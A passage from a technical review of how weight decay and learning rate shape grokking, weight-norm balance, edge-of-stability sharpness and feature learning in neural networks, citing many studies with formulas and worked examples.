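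The solution that needs the least weight can also be a mixture of memorising and the rule. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. Suppose that the memorising circuit and the rule circuit use separate weights and there are 100 examples. With one layer, the network needs the least weight to reach a given lead when it gets 62.5% of that lead from the rule and the rest from memorising. With two or more layers, it needs the least weight when it uses the rule alone.

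Weight decay's preference for solutions that need less weight does not by itself explain why networks memorise first. The rule also has to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right everywhere and one right only on the training examples, where training adjusted how strongly the model used each. When the correct table needed less weight but was slower to learn, the model grokked. When it needed more weight, test loss never fell, and when the model learned both tables equally fast, test loss fell without a delay.

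They then measured how large the weights needed to be in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They got pure memorisers by training networks on random answers, and pure rule-followers by using large training sets and checking that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. To produce the same logits, memorisers needed larger weights as the training set grew, but rule-followers did not. The size of the weights needed varied a lot with the random seed, though, and the most efficient memorisers needed smaller weights than the rule-followers.

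Their best evidence comes from networks that had already learned the rule. They trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. This happened at nearly the same dataset size for every weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Slow learning of the rule can't explain the drop, because the networks had learned it before the data was reduced.

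They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The critical size for these transformers is therefore probably below 12% of the table, whereas experiments commonly train on 30%. If other networks are similar, runs still memorising 30% of the table at the cutoff have probably not finished training.

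### When the rule cannot fit every example

Verma's comparison of the two solutions implies that the strength of weight decay should matter more when memorising fits the training set better than the rule does. Doshi and colleagues created this situation by corrupting entries in addition tables. The rule's answer for a corrupted entry differs from the training label, which raises the training loss.

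Without regularisation, their networks both learned the rule and memorised the corrupted 35%. With λ = 5, they memorised only some of the corrupted entries. With λ = 15, they memorised almost none, so training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy was 100%. For the corrupted entries, these networks gave the true sums, which they had never seen.

To see what had happened to individual units, Doshi and colleagues split each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies. If the strengths of the waves are a₁, a₂ and so on, the inverse participation ratio is

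(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)²

This ratio is 1 for a single wave and 1/97 if all 97 waves are equally strong. At λ = 15, the memorising units, which have low ratios, had almost disappeared and units with high ratios had become more common, so weight decay had turned memorising units into rule-following ones. Batch normalisation also reduced memorisation, but it kept the memorising units and reduced their outputs.

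This supports the third premise more strongly than a rise in test accuracy would, because it shows weight decay removing memorisation that was still lowering the training loss. Weight decay did this late in training, and training accuracy dropped only after the networks had reached high accuracy on both sets.

Their networks generalised from smaller training sets when weight decay was stronger. This seems to contradict Varma and colleagues, who predicted that the critical size does not depend on λ. But these networks were trained for only 2,000 updates, whereas Varma and colleagues trained theirs until accuracy stopped changing. Stronger weight decay may only have helped more of the networks learn the rule within those 2,000 updates.

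### A fast fit and a slow drift

The efficiency argument compares the two solutions but doesn't describe how training gets from one to the other. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows this in a model with three weights, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The model has to learn to add three numbers from one example, the input (1, 1, 1) with the answer 3.

All three inputs are equal, so the gradient is the same for every weight and can only move the weights up or down together. From a start at (5, 1, 0), training quickly subtracts 1 from each, and the resulting weights (4, 0, −1) fit the example. After that, weight decay shrinks the differences between the weights, while the gradient keeps their sum close to 3:

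| Accumulated decay after the fit | Weights | Output for (1, 0, 0), which should be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0, −1) | 4 |
| 1 | (2.10, 0.63, 0.26) | 2.10 |
| 3 | (1.15, 0.95, 0.90) | 1.15 |
| 5 | (1.02, 0.99, 0.99) | 1.02 |

The training loss is practically zero in every row. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the number of updates needed to get from one row to the next.

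In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues described a similar process in terms of the total size of the weights. They held this size fixed during training and recorded the final training and test losses. Plotted against size, the training loss was L-shaped, high for very small weights and about zero for larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at some size w_c. A network that starts at a larger size w₀ can fit the training set without shrinking its weights, but its test loss reaches the lowest point only after weight decay has shrunk them to w_c. This takes an accumulated decay of about ln(w₀/w_c), or 0.69 if the weights start at twice w_c.

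They tested this by training small networks to imitate another network. When the initial weights were large, the time to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Networks that started with small weights generalised quickly even without weight decay.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, object that the size of the weights can't be the whole explanation. In many ReLU networks, doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by the same number and leaves the chosen answers unchanged. Any set of answers that is possible at one size is therefore possible at every size. (The efficiency argument avoids this problem because it compares weights that produce equally large logits.)

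They proved that networks of this type, with smooth activations, train in two stages when the weights start α times larger than usual and weight decay is small. At first the weights shrink but hardly change direction, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. After about (ln α)/(ηλ) updates, it moves sharply towards a solution that fits the data with small weights. In classification, this solution scores the correct class well above the others, relative to the size of its weights.

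Lyu and colleagues illustrate the two solutions with a multiplication table that has gaps:

| Given | After the fit | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 | 1 0 3 | 1 2 3 |
| ? ? 6 | 0 0 6 | 2 4 6 |
| 3 6 ? | 3 6 0 | 3 6 9 |

The model builds a table by adding up patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The multiplication table needs one pattern, the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (1, 2, 3), but the version with zeros needs three. Weight decay favours fewer patterns because each is a product. If two weights x and y multiply to a strength of p, the sum x² + y² is at least 2|p|. The smallest penalty for a pattern is therefore proportional to its strength, and removing a weak pattern completely often reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

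A table this small only illustrates the idea. In the actual experiment, the model saw 5% of a 97 × 97 table. It fitted those entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss didn't drop until about step one million. By then the accumulated decay was about 10, while the formula gives ln 10, or 2.3. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large starting weights.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general result for regression, which doesn't need large starting weights. In the limit of small λ and small steps, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches a surface of solutions. From there, part of the pull towards zero points off the surface. That part would raise the loss, so the gradient cancels it. The rest moves the weights θ along the surface:

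dθ/ds = −Pθ

Here s is the accumulated decay, and P keeps only the part of θ in directions where the loss has no curvature. The drift stops when no small movement along the surface would make the weights smaller, though solutions with smaller weights may still exist elsewhere.

In one experiment, the model could use up to ten patterns to complete a 20 × 20 table that contained only three. The early fit used all ten. During the drift, seven shrank towards zero and the other three approached the true ones.

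Smaller weights don't always mean better answers, though. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network on a task where the answer depended on just 3 of 100,000 inputs, and the late drift towards smaller weights raised test accuracy to 100%. On another task, where the early solution was already right, the drift lowered test accuracy from 100% to nearly 50%, about the same as guessing, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay favours solutions that a given network can express with small weights, so it helps only if the true rule is one of them.

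### How leftover error builds features

Pracher and colleagues explain how a network can keep learning new features after it has fitted the training data. Their theory applies to squared error with coupled weight decay, and starts from the fact that weight decay prevents an exact fit. In the model with three weights, for example, if the loss is half the squared error, the sum settles at 9/(3 + λ) instead of 3, which is 2.99 when λ = 0.01.

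In a larger network, this leftover error is bigger for some patterns than for others. Write f for the outputs on the training set, y for the correct answers and σ = f − y for the error. The loss is

(𝒩/2)‖σ‖² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where 𝒩 is a constant, and λ′ = λ/𝒩 is the weight decay relative to it. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, where J lists how much each output changes with each weight. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and its eigenvalue Λ measures how easily training can change the outputs in that pattern.

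Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases. If K stays fixed, the error that remains in pattern j is

σⱼ = −2λ′yⱼ / (Λⱼ + 2λ′)

where yⱼ is the amount of that pattern in the correct answers. With λ′ = 0.5, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 99 keeps 1% of its error, while one with an eigenvalue of 1 keeps half. The largest relative errors are therefore in patterns that the network's current features represent poorly.

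For modular addition, the useful patterns are waves. Pracher and colleagues follow a single wave, with error σ and strength Λ:

dσ/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ′)σ − 2λ′y

dΛ/dt ≈ −aσ − 2λ′Λ

The number a measures how much correcting the output in this pattern strengthens the matching feature. They assume that it is positive and roughly constant. The output falls short of its target, so σ is negative and the term −aσ makes the feature grow, while weight decay shrinks it. Because the error adjusts quickly, its settled value can be put into the second equation:

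dΛ/dt ≈ 2λ′[ay/(Λ + 2λ′) − Λ]

A wave that is part of the task grows to a stable strength, and one that isn't (y = 0) fades. When λ′ is small, halving it roughly halves the speed of growth, so the delay, measured in updates, is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Without weight decay, no error would be left to drive this growth.

Test accuracy can still jump even though the feature grows smoothly, because many held-out answers may become correct at about the same strength.

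Suppose that the wave starts at strength Λ₀ and the network generalises at strength Λ_g. The theory then gives four conditions for generalising within T updates:

| Boundary | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | η is at least 1/(2λT) times the integral of (Λ + 2λ′)/(ay − Λ² − 2λ′Λ) from Λ₀ to Λ_g | The feature grows too slowly, and the run is still memorising at the end |
| Reach | λ < 𝒩(ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g) | The feature never gets strong enough, however long training lasts |
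| Fit | λ ≤ 𝒩Λ_fit(1 − g)/(2g) | The network doesn't fit the training set |
| Stability | η < 2/(𝒩Λ_max + 2λ) | Training becomes unstable |

In the third condition, g is the share of the target output the network must produce to get its training answers right, and Λ_fit is the strength of a typical pattern. In the fourth, Λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K, so the condition is a form of the familiar 2/η limit. Only the first condition depends on the length of training.

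### Two grids of trained networks

Pracher and colleagues tested these boundaries on addition modulo 23, using 368 of the 529 number pairs for training. They trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network at every combination of 84 learning rates, from 0.1 to 100, and 90 weight decays, from 0.000005 to 0.002. Each of the 7,560 runs used full-batch gradient descent for 24,000 updates.

At weak weight decay, the boundary between memorising and generalising was close to ηλ = 0.000109, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This is an accumulated decay of 2.6 over 24,000 updates. If only the product ηλ mattered, a plot of the boundary with learning rate against weight decay on logarithmic axes would have a slope of −1. The measured slope was −1.168, and the slope of the theory's fitted curve was −0.904. Doubling the weight decay therefore reduced the required learning rate to 45% of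 its previous value, compared with 53% on the fitted curve and 50% if only the product mattered.

They also trained a small transformer at 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, with 60,000 updates per run. Transformers don't meet the theory's assumptions, but the map looked similar. The boundary was at an accumulated decay of about 1.0. Among the runs that generalised, the median accumulated decay when test accuracy first reached 80% was 0.92.

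The grids are good evidence for the shape of the time boundary but weak evidence for the mechanism. To match the timing in the first grid, Pracher and colleagues had to slow the predicted growth about 25-fold. Their fitted values for Λ₀ and Λ_g differ by 0.03%, and they don't treat these as measurements of real features. The fit also puts the reach boundary at λ = 0.0007, the upper end of the range they fitted. They placed the fit and stability boundaries by matching them to the results, and every run in a grid used the same random seed.

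### How far the product law holds

If the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), the exponents for learning rate and weight decay should both be −1. Kataria found −0.50 and −0.64. Counting the delay from the start of training could explain part of this difference. If a network takes 2,000 steps to fit the training set and another 4,000 to generalise, doubling the weight decay would halve only the 4,000. The total would fall from 6,000 to 4,000, giving an apparent exponent of −0.58.

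Kataria also used AdamW, while Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent. But AdamW doesn't necessarily break the product law. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that transformers trained with AdamW at different settings followed nearly the same curve when time was measured by ηλ multiplied by the number of steps since memorisation. They moved along it at about 24% of the speed predicted for plain SGD. Verma, by contrast, estimated that the weights shrank 18.6 times faster than they would from weight decay alone. So even where the product law holds, it isn't enough to predict how long the delay will be in a new network.

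The learning rate can also matter more than the law predicts. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports four successive cuts in learning rate, most of them by about half. According to the law, each cut should have roughly doubled the time to generalise, but the cuts multiplied it by 2.1, 3.0, 6.8 and 2.8. The learning rate affects more than how fast the weights shrink, and weight decay also changes the effective learning rate.

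How fast the weights shrink also depends on the form of weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) compares coupled and decoupled weight decay in a linear model trained with momentum of 0.95. At the same η and λ, the slow part of the weights shrank about 20 times faster with coupled decay. It would halve in about 330 steps, compared with about 6,900 for decoupled decay. The difference arises because coupled decay is part of the gradient, so momentum multiplies its effect by up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while decoupled decay is applied separately.

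### Too much weight decay, and none

For the two-weight network from the discussion of sharp minima, it is easy to calculate how much weight decay is too much. With weight decay, its loss is

½(xy − 1)² + (λ/2)(x² + y²)

The best value of xy is 1 − λ when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.1, the network produces 90% of the right output. Once λ reaches 1, the best weights are zero.

Larger networks reach this point at very different values of λ. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), a model with a weight decay of 0.01 neither memorised nor generalised on any of four tasks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. Doshi and colleagues' networks could learn the rule and then lose it. At λ = 20, test accuracy reached 100%, then fell to the level of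 guessing as the weights shrank towards zero.

Networks other than that 20% have also grokked without weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run did, and Lyu and colleagues report that their modular addition network eventually generalised perfectly, though more gradually. In *Omnigrok*, the test loss of a network that predicted a property of molecules dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps, also without weight decay.

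In classification, cross-entropy keeps increasing the right answers' lead over the wrong ones after the network has fitted the training set, and the weights keep growing. Earlier proofs cited by Boursier and colleagues show that in many networks the weights slowly turn towards directions that give a large lead for the weights' size. Weight decay favours the same efficient solutions. Varma and colleagues suggest that such effects add to weight decay, and that the total determines how soon a network generalises. They say their theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay.

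This doesn't explain the molecule result, because that task is regression. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't happen in regression without weight decay, but the *Omnigrok* experiment seems to be a counterexample.

### The same delay without new features

A delay doesn't prove that a network has switched from memorising to a rule. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found one in a linear model that learns to copy another linear model, without weight decay. They counted an answer as correct if its error was below a threshold. When there are more examples than weights, the gap between reaching about 95% accuracy on the training data and on new data is approximately

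ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where r is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. With η = 0.01, this is about 700 steps for r = 0.5 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9.

The delay arises because the training inputs vary little in some directions. Errors in those directions hardly affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they contribute fully to the loss on new inputs. Only one set of weights fits all the examples, so the model does not move from a memorising solution to a different one. Its test loss falls smoothly, and the sudden jump in accuracy comes from the threshold used to measure accuracy.

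Linear models can also reproduce the effect of weight decay on the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in linear regression with fixed features, and in its experiments the time to generalise was proportional to 1/λ. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* reports that rescaling a part of the weights that doesn't affect predictions on the training examples changed the time of generalisation by the predicted amount. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is therefore evidence that some part of the weights is slowly shrinking, but the network need not be learning new features.

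Researchers have to look inside a network to show that its features change. Pracher and colleagues did this for addition modulo 97 and found that regular waves in the kernel kept getting stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. They also trained 40 pairs of networks, giving both networks in a pair the same starting weights, data, learning rate and weight decay. For the first 3,000 updates, an extra penalty pushed one network's kernel towards the kernel of a network they had already trained on the task. On average, the networks with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates, compared with 20,200 for their partners. The penalty may also have changed other things about the networks, but ηλ was the same within each pair, so that product alone can't explain the difference.

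## How learning rate and weight decay act on each other

In many grokking experiments, the product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) matters because it sets how fast the weights shrink. In most modern networks, shrinking the weights also gives every later step a larger effect, so weight decay partly works as a second learning rate.

### When the size of the weights changes no output

In a network with batch normalisation or similar layers, you can multiply all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 without changing its normalised output. The unit's raw activity becomes 10 times larger, but the normalisation layer divides it by a number that is also 10 times larger. Such weights are called scale-invariant. If w stands for these weights and L for the loss, then L(aw) = L(w) for every positive number a.

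Only the direction of w affects the outputs, but its length r = ‖w‖ still affects training. Differentiating both sides of L(aw) = L(w) gives a∇L(aw) = ∇L(w), so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Let ŵ = w/r be the same weights scaled to length 1. One SGD step without weight decay is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/r)∇L(ŵₜ)

Dividing by r shows how far the step moves the direction:

ŵₜ₊₁ ≈ ŵₜ − (η/r²)∇L(ŵₜ)

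The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². One factor of 1/‖w‖ comes from the gradient, which shrinks as ‖w‖ grows. The other arises because a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Adam largely cancels the effect of the gradient's size, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the gradient has length 2 when the weights have length 1:

| Length of the weights | Length of the gradient | Length of the step | Turn (radians) | Effective learning rate |
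|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If weight decay halves the length from 10 to 5, each step turns the weights four times as far, although η hasn't changed.

### The balance between growth and shrinkage

Weight decay doesn't shrink scale-invariant weights forever. Moving along w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step makes the weights slightly longer. It raises r² by η²G²/r², where G is the length of the gradient at r = 1, while weight decay lowers r² by about 2ηλr². Growth is faster when the weights are short and shrinkage is faster when they are long, so the length settles where the two are equal:

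r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

At that length, the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ)/G, and each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 2, the length settles at 4.5 and the effective learning rate at 0.005. Halving η and doubling λ reduces the length to 3.2, because the length depends on the ratio η/λ, but leaves the effective learning rate at 0.005, because the product ηλ is unchanged.

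Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues tested the formula for the length of the weights in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) by training a small, fully scale-invariant image classifier for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. The lengths closely followed the prediction except when both settings were large. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that the balance also brings all normalised layers towards the same ratio of gradient to weights, so one learning rate can suit them all.

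AdamW reaches a similar balance. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) describes training in terms of the relative update, the size of a step divided by the size of the weights. At first this depends on the learning rate η and the starting weights. Later it settles near √(2ηλ), a value set by the learning rate and the weight decay λ.

A learning rate η of 0.001 with a weight decay λ of 0.1 has the same product as η = 0.0001 with λ = 1. From the same starting weights, the first pair at first produces steps ten times as large relative to the weights, but both pairs end up changing the weights by about 1.4% per step. The second pair therefore has an effect like extra warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues measured this effect in a language model.

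In a simplified model, the gap between the squared size of the weights and its final value after t updates is e^(−2ηλt) times the initial gap, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. An accumulated decay (ηλt) of 1 closes about 86% of the gap. Training for 10,000 updates at the PyTorch defaults gives an accumulated decay of only 0.1, which closes 18%. Real networks closed the gap sooner than the model predicted.

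Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and never reach a balance. In the same model, the relative update then falls roughly as 1/√t at any learning rate. If a typical weight starts at 0.02, doubling η from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the first relative update, but after 10,000 steps it makes the relative update only about 1.5% larger. So weight decay also determines whether the choice of learning rate still matters late in training.

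### Many passes through the data

If weight decay mostly changes the effective learning rate, its benefits may have little to do with smaller weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this idea in image classifiers and language models in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023).

In one experiment, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, two collections of small photographs, started with either a large or a small learning rate. After 250 epochs, the learning rate was lowered to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same weight decay strength λ ended with the same training loss and weight size, but those that had started with a large learning rate made fewer errors on test images. Weight size and penalised loss therefore cannot explain the difference in test errors.

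Their explanation is that weight decay keeps the noise in SGD from fading. With cross-entropy loss, an example contributes less to the gradient as the network becomes more confident about it. Without weight decay, the network's confidence keeps growing, so the gradients of all the examples shrink, and so does the noise, which comes from differences between mini-batch gradients. Weight decay limits this confidence, and a large learning rate keeps the weights from settling, so the noise continues.

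D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the averaged outputs of such a run approach those of a network that minimises

L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and J lists how much each output changes with each weight. The last term favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to their weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising ηλ increased the noise and reduced ‖J‖. Test error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005, and settings of η and λ with the same product gave similar errors. Above 0.005, test error rose again although ‖J‖ kept falling.

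The test-error comparison is better supported than the proposed mechanism. D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove the conjecture, and most of their evidence for it comes from networks whose weights they averaged over many steps. When they lowered the learning rate instead of averaging, ‖J‖ changed with the learning rate in the opposite direction. The mechanism also needs mini-batches, so it can't explain why weight decay helps in full-batch modular addition.

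Kosson and colleagues found a similar advantage for large steps in image classifiers trained with AdamW. As they made the networks wider, smaller changes per step gave the lowest training loss, while larger changes gave the lowest loss on held-out images.

### One pass through the data

Language models often train on each piece of text only once, so they have little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, and found almost no gap between training and test loss even without weight decay. Yet setting λ to 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss. A penalty that only limited how closely the model fit its training data would not have done this.

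They then trained the model without weight decay, adjusting the learning rate throughout training so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the runs with weight decay. The loss curves also matched, so in this setting weight decay was equivalent to a different learning-rate schedule.

The match held only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, the runs without weight decay diverged. Weight decay can therefore keep training numerically stable where a matched learning rate doesn't.

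In *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result in mixture-of-experts language models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each word. They compared weight decay with a method that resets each block of weights to a fixed length after every update. With the same learning-rate schedule, the two methods gave different losses, and which one did better depended on the schedule. When they matched the effective learning rate of every block at every step, the loss curves nearly coincided. The final losses differed by less than 0.0002 if the weights also had the same sizes in both runs, and by a few thousandths if they did not.

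More recent work changes how far the result extends. The important difference seems to be between fresh and repeated data rather than between images and language:

- In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), weight decay gave no benefit to models with a billion weights that read 96 billion tokens (pieces of words) once. Without it they learned faster.
- In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), ordinary language models read the same text many times. They improved steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, while the usual value of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting.
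- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best weight decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights and 16 passes, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights and 8 passes. Strong weight decay slowed learning at first but gave a lower loss by the end. It also made higher learning rates and more passes worthwhile.

Weight decay reduces overfitting in language models trained on repeated text. These experiments don't show whether it works through smaller weights, the effective learning rate or continued noise, because none of them kept the effective learning rate the same with and without weight decay.

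The best λ also depends on how long training lasts. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the best value was above 0.1 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. At 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 worked better than both 0.3 and 1. This is expected if the total amount of decay matters, since a longer run accumulates more decay at the same λ.

### Weight decay at the edge of stability

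Weight decay also affects the sharpness at which training settles. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so on a simple analysis the sharpness of the training loss should settle at 2/η − λ instead of 2/η. The two values are almost the same for common settings.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found a much larger effect in one type of network. They trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. In a feed-forward network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness settled near 80 instead of the expected 99.98. Results were consistent across six random seeds. The drop appeared only above a critical weight decay, below which the sharpness settled close to the usual limit.

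In a convolutional network with η = 0.01, the sharpness still rose to about 200, but its swings around the limit died down sooner. Stronger weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both networks.

To explain these results, Saether and colleagues added weight decay to the equations for self-stabilisation, in which bouncing across a valley pushes the weights towards its wider end. As before, d is the distance from the valley floor, e is the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, α is training's upward push on the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S:

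dₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηeₜ + ηλ) dₜ

eₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηλ) eₜ + η(α − ½βdₜ² − λc)

The factor 1 − ηλ damps the sharpness's swings above and below the limit, which would otherwise continue. Small swings shrink by a factor of about e^(−ηλt/2), so they fall to about 37% of their original size when the accumulated decay, ηλt, reaches 2. This matches the behaviour of the convolutional network.

The number c = ∇S·θ explains the lower sharpness in the feed-forward network. It measures how fast the sharpness rises when all the weights grow in proportion. If c is positive, shrinking the weights lowers the sharpness, and λc is the strength of this downward push. When c exceeds α/λ + λ, weight decay can hold the sharpness down without any help from the bouncing, and the sharpness settles at

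2/η + α/λ − c

With the invented values α = 1, c = 70 and η = λ = 0.02, the threshold for c is 50.02, and the sharpness settles at 100 + 50 − 70 = 80. Saether and colleagues found that c crossed the threshold in the feed-forward network before the sharpness reached its usual limit. In the convolutional network, c stayed below the threshold while the sharpness was rising.

In the feed-forward network, the loss rose on many individual steps after the sharpness settled at 80, even though it fell overall. On a parabola with that curvature, the same learning rate of 0.02 would multiply the error by 1 − 0.02 × 80 = −0.6 at each step, so the loss would fall every time. Low sharpness therefore doesn't guarantee that training is stable. The oscillator model doesn't fully explain the rises either, because it predicts that the bouncing stops once c passes the threshold.

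### When weight decay makes a network sharper

The sign of c depends on the network. If all the weights are scale-invariant, doubling them divides the sharpness by four, so c equals −2S. Weight decay then raises the sharpness.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, observed this in networks where only some of the weights are scale-invariant. In a feed-forward network with batch normalisation, stronger weight decay led to sharper endpoints and more loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The same network without normalisation layers had no spikes at the same settings. In a language model with 187 million weights, switching off weight decay in the feed-forward blocks reduced the spikes and lowered the training loss.

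Li and colleagues describe this as a critical weight size, separate from the critical learning rate. If the scale-invariant weights have sharpness ρ at length 1, their sharpness at length r is ρ/r², and stability requires

ηρ/r² ≤ 2

This sets a minimum length for the weights and a maximum of 2/ρ for the effective learning rate η/r². Too much weight decay and too large a learning rate therefore cause the same instability in these weights. The limit predicts spikes only approximately. Li and colleagues note that the effective learning rate can often exceed it briefly without visible harm, because whether a step raises the loss depends on the curvature along the gradient.

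Whether weight decay leads to flatter solutions in such a network depends on how you measure flatness. Shrinking the weights raises the ordinary sharpness. It also raises the effective learning rate, which lowers the limit on the sharpness measured with the weights rescaled to length 1. In the example with η = 0.1, shrinking the weights from length 10 to 5 lowers that limit from 2,000 to 500.

Weight decay can also make all the minima equally sharp, so that a large learning rate can no longer rule out some and leave others. In the two-weight network, which outputs xy times its input, a large learning rate without weight decay ruled out sharp minima such as (3, 1/3). With weight decay below 1, the only minima have x = y, and they are equally sharp. Kamber and Parhi (2026) proved in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that the same holds for products of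 any number of weights, apart from two exceptional target values. In the two-weight network, once the error is small, weight decay multiplies the difference x² − y² by about e^(−2ηλt) over t updates, so it balances the weights slowly, whereas large steps can do so within a few updates.

### The effective learning rate and grokking

Researchers often attribute grokking to weight decay making the weights smaller. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested whether the effective learning rate could be the cause instead. They trained a small transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps, at many learning rates and weight decays. In half of the experiment they let the weights change size freely, and in the other half they periodically rescaled the weights to their starting size.

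The network generalised reliably with free weights only when weight decay was strong, but it generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds when the weights were rescaled. Preventing the weights from growing was therefore enough, and they didn't have to end up smaller than they started. Preventing growth also keeps the effective learning rate from falling.

This is compatible with the argument that weight decay favours the rule because the rule needs less weight. Even when the total size of the weights is fixed, a network trained with cross-entropy loss can still lower its training loss by moving weight to whichever circuit gives the right answers the largest lead over the wrong ones.

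A high effective learning rate wasn't always enough for a network to generalise. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, the networks with rescaled weights failed to generalise. They attribute this to very large inputs to the attention heads, which made the attention patterns too concentrated on single positions and hard to train. Applying weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers solved the problem, so the size of these parameters mattered separately from the effective learning rate.

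Raising the learning rate could also trigger grokking in this repaired network at a chosen time. The network was first trained at a learning rate too low for generalisation, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed which units responded to which examples, and the network then generalised. Raising it only to 0.001 had neither effect. So at least some networks that appear to have settled on memorising remain there only because their steps are too small to leave that solution.

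### One control or two

Learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ) act most like a single control late in a long run, in a network whose weights are mostly scale-invariant. Once weight decay shrinks the weights as fast as gradient updates grow them, the product ηλ determines how far each step rotates the weights. By then, however, the learning rate has already determined the size of the first steps, and the solution may depend on what happened during them.

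The learning rate η and weight decay λ are not interchangeable wherever the size of the weights affects the outputs. In a network without normalisation, λ limits how confident the network can become and determines how heavily memorising is penalised, and changing η cannot do either. The delay before grokking may still scale as 1/(ηλ) in such a network, because ηλ sets how fast the weights shrink.

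Experiments that raise η and leave λ alone are harder to interpret because, with AdamW or SGD, the change enlarges the first steps, increases the accumulated decay and, in a normalised network, raises the later effective learning rate. Lowering λ to keep ηλ constant removes most of the last two effects, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the larger early steps.

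## What large-step training does to the features a network learns

Two runs can have the same product of learning rate and weight decay and still learn different features, the patterns in the input that a network's hidden units respond to. Researchers who compare these features often report that large steps lead to simpler networks, but they use several meanings of "simpler". Solution consolidation is a descriptive label for what these meanings have in common: the network comes to rely on fewer, more widely shared components. It has no single agreed measure. Researchers have looked at:

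- active units, the share of hidden units that respond to a given input
- independent units, the number left after ignoring units with tiny weights and counting near-copies as one
- rank, the number of independent ways in which changing the weights can change the outputs
- prunability, how much accuracy survives when someone removes part of the network
- sharing, the number of training examples that use the same unit

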